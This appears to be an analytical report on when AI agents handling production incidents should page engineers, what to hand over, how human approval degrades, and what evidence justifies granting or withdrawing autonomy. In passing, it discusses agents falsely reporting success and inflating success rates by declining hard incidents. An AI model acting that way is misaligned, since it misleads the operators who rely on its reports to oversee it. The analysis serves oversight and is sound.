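How long an agent should try before it calls someone depends on what a failed attempt costs. Suppose an attempt takes *a* minutes and works with probability *p*, and a person would need *r* minutes to end the incident. A failed attempt adds *m* minutes to the person's work, through new damage and the time it takes to find out what the agent did. Paging at once ends the incident in *r* minutes. Trying first takes, on average,

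$$a + (1-p)(r+m)$$

minutes, because the agent always spends *a* and a person has to step in only after a failure. This is less than *r* when

$$p > \frac{a+m}{r+m}$$

The agent can also page a person and attempt the repair at the same time. The person starts work immediately, so a failed attempt adds only the extra *m* minutes, and the average becomes *pa* + (1 − *p*)(*r* + *m*). This is faster on average than paging and leaving the system alone when *p* exceeds *m*/(*r* + *m* − *a*). The table uses a five-minute attempt and a person who needs 40 minutes.

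| Minutes added by a failed attempt | Success chance needed to try first | Success chance needed to try while paging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 42% | 36% |
| 60 | 65% | 63% |

Even a poor agent should try first if failed attempts are harmless, but if a failed attempt adds an hour, the agent has to succeed about two times in three to be worth trying first. The best configuration in Incident-Arena passed 64% of its trials, which would fall just short.

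Paging an engineer during the attempt, rather than after it fails, saves an average of (1 − *p*)*a* minutes. For a five-minute attempt that works 80% of the time, that is one minute, but it means waking an engineer for the four in five incidents that the agent would have resolved alone. For a 20-minute attempt that works half the time, it saves ten minutes. Paging early barely reduces the damage from a bad attempt, as the last row shows. When that damage could be large, the agent should page an engineer and only investigate.

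Operators can easily underestimate *m*. Suppose 95% of failed attempts do no harm and the other 5% each add ten hours. Then *m* is 30 minutes on average, and the agent needs at least a 50% chance of success to justify trying first. But there is a 36% chance that none of an operator's first 20 failures is harmful, and an operator who then set *m* to zero would let the agent try first with only a 12.5% chance of success.

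False reports of success raise *m* as well, since the agent doesn't page anyone about an incident it has closed. If half of its failures went unnoticed for three hours, *m* would be at least 90 minutes and the threshold would be 73%. Following Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously" would lower both.

The calculation also shows when the agent should give up. Suppose half of incidents are routine, with a 90% chance of repair per attempt, and half are new, with a 10% chance, and the agent can't tell which is which. Its first attempt has a 50% chance of success, enough to justify trying if a failure adds 20 minutes. After a failure, the incident is 90% likely to be new, so the next attempt has only an 18% chance. That is below the threshold, which is now 31% even allowing for the longer time a person will need, so the agent should page someone after one failure. An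 agent that keeps trying, as in Hochstein's scenario, ignores the evidence that the incident is probably new.

### Whether the agent knows it is stuck

Tane's rule would avoid even that first failed attempt, provided the agent could tell a new incident from a familiar one. In March 2026, Palcuie, a member of Anthropic's reliability team, described in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* how an agent can miss the difference. The servers running Claude use a KV cache to store intermediate results for text they have already processed. When the cache breaks, the servers have to process that text again, so the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear. Each time Claude is shown the graph, its diagnosis is that traffic has risen and the company needs more servers.

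Palcuie has corrected Claude six or seven times for confusing correlation with cause. He says a written note teaches it about this one pattern, but it keeps making the same mistake elsewhere. The graph fits both the right explanation and the wrong one, so an agent can study it closely and become more confident in the wrong one. Its confidence depends on the evidence it collected, and that evidence doesn't show which query it failed to run. New failures often look like old ones at first, which makes them especially easy to misjudge.

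Agents sometimes run the right query. The team behind Kiro, an AI coding service from Amazon, uses an agent to investigate alarms about the models it serves. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that looked like a capacity shortage across a whole model. The agent matched every error with a record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of errors came from two isolated groups of servers, while the rest had none. A general shortage would not have produced that pattern.

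Palcuie reports a similar success from New Year's Eve, when Claude was investigating server errors and noticed that about 200 accounts were all sending exactly 22 images. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie himself would have filed a software bug and not alerted the fraud team. He considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence but does not trust it to explain an incident, and he says it does not fix Anthropic's incidents. Models have improved since the talk, but the evidence can still fit two explanations.

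Teams have found partial remedies. When Claude drafts an incident review, Palcuie's team tells it to insert a to-do for a person wherever it is unsure, and treats the review as unofficial until someone has resolved them all. This helps only where Claude recognizes that it is unsure. The Kiro team sends ambiguous questions to models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, since models share blind spots.

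At the software company LaunchDarkly, an agent proposes a repair only if its confidence is medium or high. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes a second agent that rechecks the evidence and the plan, and sends rejected plans to a person. To use a label such as "high" in deciding when to page someone, the operator needs to know how often repairs with that label succeed. If an agent reports 90% confidence, but its past repairs at that level worked 60% of the time, the operator should use 60% when deciding whether to page someone. For new kinds of incident, there may be too few past cases to calculate a success rate.

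A fixed rule for when to page a person avoids relying on the agent's judgement. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent on the team that maintains the company's build and test system. Its example of a rule is to page someone when the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment window. The agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. If nobody were paged until then, and a person would need 40 minutes to make the repair, the agent's attempt would need at least a 35% chance of success to be worth the wait, even if a failed attempt did no harm.

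### What the engineer needs on arrival

A good handover saves engineers some of the time that Bainbridge's operators spent building up their picture of the plant. At Kiro, an alarm fired at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday because a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted its findings to the incident ticket within 13 minutes and 35 seconds. They covered the effect on customers, the explanations it had ruled out, the two that remained (a software bug or a problem with scaling capacity), and a recommended next step. Every claim linked to the query behind it. The engineer only had to decide whether to escalate or address the bug.

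This agent had changed nothing in production. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of its tool calls only read data, and its access to AWS accounts is read-only. The team can put controls on the other 3.1% of calls. The read-only access matters more than the share of calls that only read, because a single call can be destructive.

An agent that has tried a repair has to hand over more information than one that hasn't. Suppose it turned off checkout's retries, then stopped partway through rolling back the payment service. A usable handover might look like this.

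| Item | Example | Why the engineer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on customers | 12% of checkouts fail, up from 4% before the agent acted | Shows that the repair may have made things worse |
| Changes still in force | Retries are off, and half the copies run release 41 | The system is in a state that no written procedure covers |
| Evidence | Memory rose steadily after release 42, with a link to the query | The engineer can check it without starting again |
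| Ruled out | Database overload, because its response times are normal | Saves repeating the test, and exposes a bad one |
| Not known | Whether release 41 can read today's payment records | Finishing the rollback could be dangerous |
| Agent's status | Stopped at 2:38 a.m., write access withdrawn | Nothing will change under the engineer's hands |

The list of changes should come from the tools' own logs. Google's central stop button can handle the last row if an agent is still acting.

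People taking over a failed repair need a summary as well as the complete record, since nobody can read it all during an outage. AI Operator posts its whole investigation history when it escalates. For shift changes, Palcuie's team asks Claude to summarize the 200 to 400 messages from a London day in one paragraph, with links to the discussions. This only works if the people on call write down what they do as they do it.

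An agent handing over a failed repair should give the facts before its conclusions. Palcuie says a new colleague would immediately believe Claude's explanation about capacity. Google's AI Alert, which has about two minutes to collect evidence before an alarm reaches an engineer, therefore favours verifiable facts with links over speculation.

Better handovers make it sensible to page a person sooner. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis cut the average time to mitigate incidents by 10% in Google's A/B tests. Dashboards built automatically for each incident cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support. If a handover cut the time a person needs by 44%, from 40 minutes to about 22, the agent would need a higher chance of success to justify trying a repair before paging. The threshold would rise from 12.5% to 23% if a failed attempt does no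 harm, and from 65% to 79% if it adds an hour.

### When approval stops being a check

Requiring a person to approve each repair may avoid late handover, but it works less well as the agent improves. Suppose an agent proposes 40 repairs a week and 38 are good. Checking each one properly takes ten minutes, or nearly seven hours a week in total, while glancing at all of them takes 20 minutes. An engineer who approves everything is right 95% of the time and may go days without seeing a bad proposal, so they mostly learn from experience that careful checking was unnecessary.

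Bainbridge described the same difficulty in control rooms. Even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, the person who must decide which of the computer's decisions to accept has an impossible job.

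Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people who rely too much on automation can make obvious errors even in subjects they know well. Their case studies cover Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and military air defence. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect code reviewers to tire and rubber-stamp changes if AI increases the amount of code four- to tenfold. They don't make this claim about repairs, but an engineer reading a proposed repair at 3 a.m. has less time than a code reviewer and more reason to approve it.

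Rubber-stamping changes the value of approval. For an action that could cause a ten-hour outage, a 15-minute approval pays off above a 2.5% chance of harm only with a reviewer who catches every harmful action. If the reviewer catches only a fraction *c* of them, the condition is

$$c \times p_{\text{harm}} \times 600 > 15$$

At one in five, review is worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds 12.5%. Below that, the company would do better to let the agent act without review, forbid the action, or improve the review.

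A second agent can filter out bad plans before an engineer sees them, as at LaunchDarkly, where the on-call engineer reviews the resulting code change. This saves time, but the bad plans that remain are rarer and probably harder to spot. Deliberately faulty proposals could keep reviewers alert, but they are better kept for drills than mixed into the live queue. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Having engineers write down their own diagnosis before they see the agent's is more promising, at least for the riskiest repairs. In the trial Tane suggests, the agent instead posts its analysis before any engineer looks, and after two weeks the team counts how often people reached a conclusion the agent hadn't. Reading the agent's answer first is likely to lower that count.

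The habit of approving repairs at a glance may be invisible until something goes wrong. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) discusses a pattern that the researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker described. New technology raises expectations and adds complexity, and people cope through workarounds that hide the complexity from everyone else. When the workarounds can't handle a case, others call it human error. Approving at a glance is such a workaround, since it lets one engineer keep up with 40 proposals a week. After a bad repair, the record will show that a person approved it, so others may call the failure human error.

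### Keeping people in practice

Suppose five engineers share 50 incidents a month equally. If agents resolve 90% of them, each engineer goes from handling ten a month to handling one, which is likely to be unusual. Palcuie worries that junior engineers will never get the easy incidents they would have learned from, and that senior engineers will have less reason to remove underlying faults once pages stop waking them. He has no measurements of either effect. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

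In Google's podcast interview *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, Nash argues that more AI creates a need for more experts. She recalls a speaker who said his team had "stumbled upon" ways to end metastable failures. When she asked how, the answer was essentially that some very capable people had turned up and worked it out. Bainbridge held that a deep understanding of a system develops only through use and feedback. The job Google has in mind for people, designing limits for agents, requires that understanding, but an engineer can write a good rule about moving traffic without ever having moved it during an outage.

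Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If the five engineers each took two routine incidents per month, ten repairs would last 40 minutes instead of five minutes, adding almost six hours of disruption, which gives Google's objection some force. Drills on a test system avoid disrupting customers, and the software that injects faults to test agents can also be used to train people. People can't rehearse faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended training in general strategies, using problems known to the trainer but not to the trainee. For engineers who work with agents, some drills should begin after the agent has failed, with a repair half finished and a wrong diagnosis stated confidently on the ticket.

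## What evidence supports letting an agent act alone

Before letting an agent repair incidents without approval, an operator needs to know how often the agent succeeds and how often it does harm, compared with the people or software now doing the work. Zhao and colleagues rank the available tests by how much of the real job each includes. They argue that claims about an agent should not go beyond what its most realistic test supports.

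| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Which agent diagnoses the same cases best | What a repair would have done |
| Replayed production incidents | How the agent diagnoses faults the company really had | Incidents nobody noticed, and repairs nobody tried |
| Live test system | Whether the service recovers, and what else the agent breaks | Whether real faults resemble the injected ones |
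| Watching production without acting | How the agent copes with today's alerts and missing data | Whether its repairs would work |
| Limited production trial with a comparison group | Whether incidents end better than before | Harm too rare for the trial to catch |

Replaying a real incident is a more realistic test than an artificial case, but the record contains what engineers chose to collect once they suspected a cause, so the agent benefits from some of their hindsight. Google replays recent incidents every night. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an agent's repair counts as correct only if it exactly matches the verified one, including the program and version, so a vague suggestion to "roll back" fails. This is a strict test of agreement with engineers. If they restarted a service and the agent would have rolled it back, the replay can't show which repair was better.

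A live test system can show whether an agent's repair works, because the system responds to it. It can also show what an agent would do if nothing stopped it. In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues put a policy layer between the agent and the system. This layer confines changes to the benchmark's own resources and records every forbidden attempt. They also hide the fault injector's telemetry, which would reveal the fault to the agent. However, injected faults are usually simpler than real ones, which may develop slowly or start at an outside supplier.

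Running an agent in shadow mode, where it watches production without acting, exposes problems that a test system leaves out. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, lists missing data, needless escalations, fragile connections between systems, and corrections that employees had been making unnoticed. But when the agent and the engineer choose different repairs, only the engineer's gets tried. If they agree in 80 incidents out of 100 and the engineer's repair always works, the agent's success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

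Only a trial with a comparison group can narrow that range and show whether the agent improves on current practice. The operator should assign incidents to the groups at random, because people who pick incidents for an agent will tend to pick the easy ones.

### The audit of published systems

Zhao and colleagues graded 22 systems built on language models by what each did in tests, not by what its designers intended. Fourteen give advice, six investigate without changing anything, and two have permission to make changes. Neither of those two has results from a controlled test in production.

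One of the two is Stratus, whose developers tested it on live benchmarks. The other, Nissist, works from written troubleshooting guides. It carries out the steps its software supports and leaves the rest to engineers. Nissist was evaluated in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, which can show that engineers find it usable but is far too small to measure harm. Twelve of the 22 systems have evidence from deployment or users, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. There is less evidence for agents with more authority because testing a repair in production exposes customers to any mistakes the agent makes.

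A second survey, by Bilal and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It classifies eight of 13 systems as read-only and five as able to propose or make limited changes. Four of the five made changes when tested, but no test covered the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, executing it and rolling it back. The survey's reviewers did not classify the systems independently of one another, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

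Both surveys depend on what companies publish, and companies may have better evidence that they keep private. Some publish much more about coding than about operations. For example, *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one Microsoft team produced code changes three times as fast with the paper's optimisation tools as with the best coding agents. The paper also describes AutoSRE, which is meant to automate incident repair, but reports no production outcomes for it.

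### Fifteen months of Narya

The best production evidence Zhao and colleagues found is about Narya, a system without a language model. Narya predicts when a physical machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud is about to fail and acts before the customers' virtual machines on it go down. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) reports that Narya had run in production for 15 months.

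When Narya predicts that a host will fail, it chooses from a short list of actions that engineers wrote in advance. It can stop placing new virtual machines on the host, move the running ones elsewhere, reload the host's operating system, send the host for diagnosis, or do nothing. For each kind of predicted failure, it first assigns these actions to hosts at random and counts the interruptions that follow each one.

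The counting rules prevent an action from looking better than it is. The count of interruptions starts when Narya chooses an action, so it includes any that happen before a slow action takes effect. If Narya moves virtual machines to another host, interruptions there count too. A host that Narya flags twice in one experiment gets the same action both times. Its underlying condition is probably related on the two occasions, so the groups' results would no longer be independent if it got a different action the second time.

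Across nine experiments in March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware failures it targeted by 26.2% compared with the previous fixed policy, even though about a fifth of the hosts it flagged were not failing and it missed about half of the real failures. Choosing the best action every time would have reduced interruptions by 35.4%. False alarms do little harm when the action is mild, since moving a virtual machine off a healthy host usually causes only a brief pause. The experiments compared Narya with older automation, so they don't show that it makes better decisions than an engineer.

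Some of the experiments contradicted what engineers expected. About 85% of hosts that logged a certain disk-controller error failed within a week, so moving virtual machines off them early seemed sure to help. At first it made no significant difference, because most of the hosts failed too fast or had disks too damaged for a move. A benefit of about 28% became clear only after 140 days. Reloading the operating system had looked promising for the same error in offline tests, but it failed on all 51 hosts where Narya tried it in production, because they didn't meet the conditions for a reload.

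*Deoxys* (2024), which presents a rival system trained on past data, objects that learning from live experiments requires a start-up period, during which service can get worse. Some customers do get the inferior action until the results are in. The best answer to this objection is the 51 failed reloads, which offline evidence had favoured.

A comparison group can also make a system look better than it is. In mid-2020, a firmware update caused one of Narya's rules to flag many healthy hosts. Narya's estimated savings jumped in July because the old policy would have reacted badly to so many false alarms. Levy and colleagues lowered the estimate, reasoning that engineers would have fixed the old policy by then.

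Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* reports that a successor, in use since 2024, cut reboots by over 36% more.

Narya's method requires that a few actions be repeated on many similar machines and that software can count the outcome. An agent that composes a new sequence of commands for each incident never repeats an action often enough to test it this way. An operator could still test an agent this way by restricting it to one type of incident and a few possible repairs.

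### What operators report

Malik reports that agents in Azure's network operations resolve over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories. He reports that they act unnecessarily in under 5% of cases and that no case has visibly affected customers. These are among the strongest published claims for agents that act alone, but Malik doesn't give the numbers needed to interpret them.

The share of all incidents that fall into well-understood categories is missing. If it is 30%, agents resolve about 27% of all incidents; if it is 80%, they resolve about 72%. The number of repairs is also missing. No visible harm in 300 repairs would be weak evidence of safety, while the same result in 30,000 would be strong. Malik credits the absence of harm to the safety framework, so an operator who copied the agent without its limits couldn't expect the same result.

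In a controlled test at Google, AI-written hypotheses cut time to mitigate by 10%, but the AI only advised engineers. They could ignore a wrong hypothesis and lose only a few minutes, whereas an agent acting alone on it would have made the wrong repair. The 44% reduction from Google's dashboards also came from helping people. AI Operator acts alone on minor incidents and has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues publish no success or harm rates for it.

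Counts of incidents are even harder to interpret. Microsoft described 35,000 incidents as "mitigated" in March 2026, then repeated the figure in April but described them as "handled autonomously". Neither report includes the number of failures, and "handled" could include incidents that an agent investigated but a person repaired.

### How many clean incidents are enough

A trial can show an agent's benefits much sooner than its safety. An operator needs about 200 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failed repairs from 20% to 10%, and far more to show that serious harm is rare.

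Suppose an agent has handled *n* independent incidents without a harmful action. If its true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean incidents | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Time needed at 50 incidents a month |
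|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | Under three weeks |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Six months |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Five years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Fifty years |

An agent that meets the permitted rate may still fail the test. One that does harm on average once in 2,000 incidents, half the permitted rate in the third row, has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 incidents without doing harm. If it does harm once, the operator needs about 4,700 incidents in total to support the same bound.

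The acceptable rate of harm depends on what the agent could break. If acting alone saves 30 minutes per incident and a harmful action causes a ten-hour outage, the agent saves time overall as long as it does harm in fewer than one incident in 20. A record of about 60 incidents with no harm would support a rate that low. Saved time can't make up for destroying the only copy of customers' orders, so the operator should forbid that action whatever the agent's record.

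A short trial with no failures can look far more reassuring than it is. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) gives Azure's interruption rate as about ten per 100 virtual machines per year. At that rate, a one-day test on 100 machines would have a 97% chance of recording no interruptions. If a bad change doubled the rate, the chance would still be about 95%.

The formula also assumes that the incidents are independent. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (Mukkolakkal, 2026) reports 300 autonomous cycles of investigation and repair by an agent with write access to one Elasticsearch cluster, a group of machines running a search database. Three hundred independent incidents without a failure would put the upper bound at 1%. But the agent normally starts a cycle every five minutes, so 300 cycles take about 25 hours, and neighbouring cycles examine nearly the same system. They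 therefore provide much less evidence than 300 independent incidents would. Similarly, if one network fault sets off alarms in 200 services and an agent repairs each of them, the repairs should count as far fewer than 200 incidents.

An incident should also count as clean only if someone would have noticed any harm. If an operator detects only half of harmful actions, it needs 6,000 apparently clean incidents to support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful actions. Levy and colleagues found that Narya could harm customers in ways that didn't show up in its interruption count, so they began monitoring support tickets as well.

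Finally, an agent's record applies only to the model, tools and system that produced it. If the operator installs a new model after 2,500 clean incidents and then sees 500 more, only those 500 count as the current agent's record, and they support a bound of only 0.6%. The older incidents are still evidence, and replaying them can reveal whether the new model is worse at diagnosis, but nobody has a reliable rule for how much weight to give them. Agents that learn from their work make this harder. AutoSRE, for example, strengthens the investigation paths that resolved past incidents and gradually weakens unused ones, so its behaviour can drift without a new release.

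Narya gives observations less weight as they age, and those older than about three months count for almost nothing. An operator that counted only the last three months of an agent's record would need 1,000 incidents a month, all handled without harm, to show that the agent does harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 incidents. Few companies have that many incidents of one kind.

### Success rates and easy incidents

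An agent can raise its success rate by declining hard incidents. Suppose 600 of 1,000 eligible incidents are easy and 400 are hard. Two equally skilled agents each repair 95% of the easy incidents they attempt and 40% of the hard ones.

| | Attempts everything | Attempts only easy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents attempted | 1,000 | 600 |
| Incidents resolved | 730 | 570 |
| Success rate among attempts | 73% | 95% |
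| Share of eligible incidents resolved | 73% | 57% |
| Failed attempts | 270 | 30 |

The selective agent may well be better to deploy, since it makes a ninth as many failed repairs. But its 95% success rate is a poor measure of how much work it saves engineers. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many incidents were eligible and how many the agent attempted.

Selection distorts comparisons of speed too. Suppose people need 20 minutes for an easy incident and two hours for a hard one, for an average of 60 minutes across the same 1,000 incidents. An agent that resolves all the easy ones in two minutes looks 30 times as fast as people when compared with that average, but it is only ten times as fast on the same incidents. If people still handle the hard ones, the overall average falls by 18%, to about 49 minutes. Malik reports that agents resolve incidents about a hundred times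 faster than people, but this covers only the incidents the agents handled, so it needs to be checked against human times for the same incidents.

Operators can prevent most of this distortion by defining the eligible incidents before a trial and counting all of them, including those the agent declines. Narya's experiments similarly keep a host in its assigned group even when the planned move of its virtual machines fails.

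### Raising and withdrawing authority

An operator can require approval for some of an agent's actions and not others, such as letting it restart a crashed service alone but requiring approval for a database change. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) recommends assessing an agent's abilities separately from its permissions. Its example is an agent on a data platform that can carry out multi-step repairs but works under supervision because some of them, such as rerunning missed data jobs, are risky. The company can tighten or loosen that supervision without reassessing the agent's abilities. However, if the company is tightening supervision because its telemetry has changed, the agent's abilities may have changed too.

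Granting authority by incident type also leaves less evidence for each decision. An agent with 3,000 clean incidents spread evenly over 30 types has 100 of each, which supports an upper bound of only 3% on the failure rate for any one type. A good record with restarts is little help in judging rollbacks. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with a repair that is frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically. Evidence also builds up fastest for this kind of repair.

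Azure's network agents gain authority only after a minimum period of good results. Malik lists five measures: the success rate, the time to resolution, and how often the agents act wrongly, trigger a rollback or have a person overrule them. At Google, an agent first needs approval to act, then gains more autonomy in specific scenarios after it matches verified human repairs at a statistically significant rate. Because that standard measures agreement with experts, an operator using it would still need to measure how customers are affected once the agent acts alone.

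An agent should lose authority much faster than it gains it. Azure's system automatically reduces the agent's authority in a category after too many failures there within a set time. Suppose repairs in a category normally fail 5% of the time, and three failures in 20 incidents trigger a reduction. If the failure rate rises to 20%, the next 20 incidents have a 79% chance of triggering it. At the normal rate, the chance is about 8%, and a false trigger does little more than add some extra approvals.

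Observed outcomes can't quickly reveal an increase in rare harm. If the rate of serious harm rises from 1 in 1,000 incidents to 1 in 100, the agent will still handle about 100 more incidents on average before the first harmful one. A single serious case should therefore be enough to withdraw its authority to act alone. Operators can also act before any harm occurs. Zhao and colleagues propose returning an agent to shadow mode after a significant change in its tools or telemetry, until new replays and limited trials again support letting it act alone.

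Continuing to test alternative repairs in a small share of cases can reveal when the best repair has changed, even if nobody announced a change. Narya tests alternatives in 5% to 10% of cases. For one kind of disk timeout, doing nothing seemed slightly better in early 2020, but from late March, moving virtual machines was consistently better. Levy and colleagues never found out why, but Narya switched to moving the machines because it was still testing both options. An operator could similarly send one in ten incidents to engineers, to compare their results with the agent's and give them regular practice.

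Engineers also need enough spare capacity to take repairs back from the agents. If failures rise across all categories, Azure's system can switch every agent back to only giving advice. If agents had been resolving 90% of incidents, this would multiply the engineers' repair work by ten, probably during a large outage. The sudden increase would be smaller if agents lost authority for the most dangerous actions first and could still do simple restarts.
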